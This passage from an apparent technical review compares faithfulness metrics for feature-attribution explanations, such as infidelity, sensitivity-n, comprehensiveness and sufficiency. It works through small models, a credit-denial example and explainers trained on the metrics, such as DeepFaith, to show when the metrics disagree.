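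A mismatch in units may lower the agreement further. As printed, the study's formula for sensitivity-n adds up the attributions of the removed pixels, while its formula for infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in its pixel, so no single map can be in the right units for both. For example, in the linear model f = 3·x1 + x2 at (1, 4), removing x1 lowers the output by 3 and removing x2 lowers it by 4. Gradient times input is (3, 4), which has a perfect correlation on sensitivity-1 but an infidelity of about 2.4, even after optimal scaling. The gradient is (3, 1), which has a correlation of −1 and an infidelity of zero. The two metrics rank these attributions in opposite orders, even though both attributions describe the model perfectly.

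### Noise, consistency and stability

Sampling error also lowers the correlation between metrics. If two metrics measure the same property but half of the variance in each one's scores is noise, their expected correlation is 0.5. In general, the highest expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two metrics' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variance that isn't noise. Gevaert and colleagues found that repeated runs of sensitivity-n on the same large photograph gave very different scores, so its low correlations with other metrics on those photographs would be hard to interpret without correcting for noise.

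They also measured how consistently each metric ranks the 14 methods across images, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Most metrics had fairly low values, and no metric had the highest alpha on every dataset. Impact Coverage had the highest values on the three datasets where it could run.

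Low consistency may reflect real differences between images rather than a fault in the metric. Occlusion might explain one photograph better and integrated gradients another, because the model combines features differently in the two. High consistency doesn't prove that a metric is good, since one that scored maps only on smoothness would rank the methods almost identically on every image.

Gevaert and colleagues advise evaluators to run a small pilot study, drop the metrics with low consistency, and then choose metrics that correlate weakly with each other. The consistency check is necessary because a metric that returned random numbers would have almost no correlation with any other, so choosing by weak correlation alone would select it as a source of new information. In their example with 64 ImageNet photographs, they dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3.

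MetaQuantus, which Hedström, Bommer and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests a metric's stability directly by changing the input or the model. The metric's results should stay nearly the same after a minor change and differ clearly after a disruptive one. A metric that fails the first test is too noisy, and one that fails the second isn't responding to the explanation.

In the disruptive test, a large change in infidelity after a disruption may only reflect the size of the model's output changes. Adversarial training may have lowered every method's infidelity on the MNIST network for the same reason. Running the test on infidelity divided by the variance of the output changes is therefore safer.

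### Can the metrics reverse each other's rankings?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect the metrics to disagree even without noise. They rewrite eight metrics in terms of comparisons, assessment and aggregation, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input and randomly perturbed copies | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
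| Faithfulness correlation | The input and copies without a random set of n features | The observed change paired with the summed attributions | Pearson correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input and a copy without the top k features | The fall in the score | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The input and a copy with only the top k features | The fall in the score | None needed |

The eight metrics form three groups. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether attributions match changes in the model's score. Metrics such as comprehensiveness test whether the model depends on the selected features, and metrics such as sufficiency test whether those features are enough to support the prediction. A larger fall in the score is better for comprehensiveness, and a smaller one is better for sufficiency.

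Shanklin and colleagues use their model with four on-off features to prove that the choice of metric matters. Infidelity and comprehensiveness rank two attributions for this model in opposite orders. With a third attribution and a third metric, sufficiency, every pair of metrics disagrees on the order of at least two attributions.

The disagreement comes from how the features interact. To see this, suppose we replace the model with an additive one that has the same score of 20 and the same drops of 12, 3, 2 and 1 when we remove single features. Infidelity doesn't change, because its perturbations remove only one feature at a time.

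| Attribution | Infidelity, either model | Sufficiency, original model | Comprehensiveness, original model | Sufficiency, additive model | Comprehensiveness, additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 | 3 | 15 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 | 15 | 3 |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first on the original model, but all three rank the attributions in the same order on the additive model. When features contribute independently, the features that matter most alone are also the best ones to keep and the most damaging to remove, whereas with interactions these can be three different sets.

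The proof shows that reversals are possible, which takes only one constructed model. Determining how common they are on trained networks requires experiments.

### Different questions or unreliable metrics?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves several choices open. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of attributions can be read as a prediction of output changes, a ranking, or a selection of a few important features. Each metric tests one of these readings, so the right metric depends on how people will use the explanation.

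Shanklin and colleagues cite a harsher conclusion from a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". On this view, the metrics are meant to measure the same property, and their disagreement shows that some measure it badly.

Shanklin and colleagues reject this reading because their framework reproduces each metric exactly, which shows that the metrics define different quantities rather than estimating one quantity with different errors. But this doesn't rule out the reading, because two formulas can differ even when their inventors intend both as indicators of the same thing. Thermometers in the ear and the mouth, for example, measure different quantities, and doctors use both to estimate core body temperature. The two readings are also compatible, since a metric can define a distinct quantity and still measure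 it unreliably.

Some evidence could separate them:

- **Repeated runs.** If an explanation's score changes when only the random seed changes, the metric is noisy. Disagreement that remains after correcting for this noise needs another explanation.
- **Additive models.** With the units and signs handled correctly, all the metrics should give the correct attribution the best score, or a share of it. If one of them doesn't, it has a flaw that a difference in questions can't excuse.
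- **Interaction strength.** If the metrics ask different questions, their disagreement should grow as we strengthen the interactions in a model. Disagreement due to sampling noise has no particular reason to follow that pattern.

Differences in what metrics measure can matter to people outside the field, as in credit decisions. When US lenders refuse credit, they send notices giving their principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by their Shapley values, relative to an applicant whom the lender would approve. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices with a fixed number of reasons, this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation in which sets of factors are drawn according to the Shapley kernel.

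They then imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high use of existing credit, which together raise the model's risk score by 4 but have no effect separately. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones.

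This suggests naming the two interacting factors instead, as occlusion would. That notice is better for an applicant who can change only one thing or who needs to find an error in the record. An applicant who can correct everything in the notice would do better with the Shapley version, because correcting the factors it lists lowers the score by 5.5 rather than 4. Neither notice misstates how the model behaves, and more sampling would not show which one the lender should send.

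Shanklin and colleagues don't claim that this is conclusive evidence against Shapley values. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty. Occlusion therefore gives both factors a score of zero, and the notice would omit a real reason for the refusal.

### Explainers trained on the metrics

If a metric defines a good explanation, it can also serve as a training objective. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to produce explanations that score well on ten metrics. Four of them, including faithfulness correlation and a version of infidelity, compare summed attributions with output changes. The other six are forms of ranked deletion or insertion.

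The training works as follows.

1. Run several existing attribution methods on each input.
2. Discard explanations that are nearly identical to others.
3. Score the rest on all ten metrics and keep only those that pass a threshold on every one.
4. Train a transformer to imitate the remaining explanations and, at the same time, to maximise the correlation between its summed attributions and the output changes from removing sets of features.

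The trained network then explains a new input in a single pass. Guo and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks with images, text and tables, and report that it had the highest overall faithfulness across the ten metrics.

They also offer a theoretical substitute for ground truth by proving that an attribution with the highest possible correlation for every collection of removals is optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that such an attribution exists, but none does for the small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3. Removing {1}, {2} or {2, 3} lowers the score by 2, 1 or 1 respectively. A perfect correlation then requires {2} and {2, 3} to have the same total attribution, so feature 3 must get zero. Removing {1}, {1, 3} or {2} lowers the score by 2, 3 or 1 respectively, so a perfect correlation requires feature 3 to get more than zero, which contradicts the first requirement.

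The assumption holds for an additive model in which every feature raises the score, but the metrics agree in that case anyway. It can fail even for a linear model if some features lower the score, because DeepFaith restricts attributions to between 0 and 1 and ignores the sign of output changes. For f = 2·x1 − x2 at (1, 1), removing feature 1 changes the score by 2, while removing both features changes it by only 1. But with no negative attributions, the total for both features can't be lower than the attribution for feature 1 alone.

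DeepFaith's version of infidelity is also much more lenient than the original, because it replaces the squared error with a correlation. On the small model's seven removals, the absurd attribution (100, 2, 1), scaled down to between 0 and 1, would again score better than occlusion. A good score therefore doesn't show that the attributions predict the size of any output change.

The training examples had to pass the same ten metrics that Guo and colleagues use for the final comparison, and the training objective closely resembles four of them. The high scores show that the network learned to do well on these tests, including on inputs where it can't query the model, which is useful if explanations have to be fast. But the scores are poor evidence that its explanations are better than those of methods not trained on the tests. *Rethinking Robustness* makes the same objection to GreedyAS, an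 attribution method that directly optimises a robustness metric and so can be expected to win comparisons that use that metric.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* trains an explainer on ranked insertion instead. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps only the k features with the highest attributions, and rewards the explainer if the model's output stays close to the original. Averaged over many values of k, this reward approximates the area under the insertion curve.

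The paper shows that the best ranking also gives the best set of features for every k if each best set contains the one before it. Interactions can break this condition too. For f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the best single feature to keep is feature 1, but the best pair is {2, 3}.

The paper also reports good results on metrics outside its training objective, which are better evidence than a high insertion score. But one of these metrics counts how many features must be deleted to change the prediction, which is close to what the training rewards. Another measures stability, and a constant explanation would get a perfect score on it. Infidelity or sensitivity-n would be a more informative test because they check the sizes of the attributions, which can be arbitrary even when the ranking is excellent.

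A trained explainer can also go out of date. DeepFaith's network doesn't use the model after training, so its explanations would stay the same if we randomised the model's final layer. It would therefore fail the check that all five methods passed in 2019. The explanations would also stay the same after an ordinary update to the model, so anyone using such an explainer would have to retrain it and score it again.
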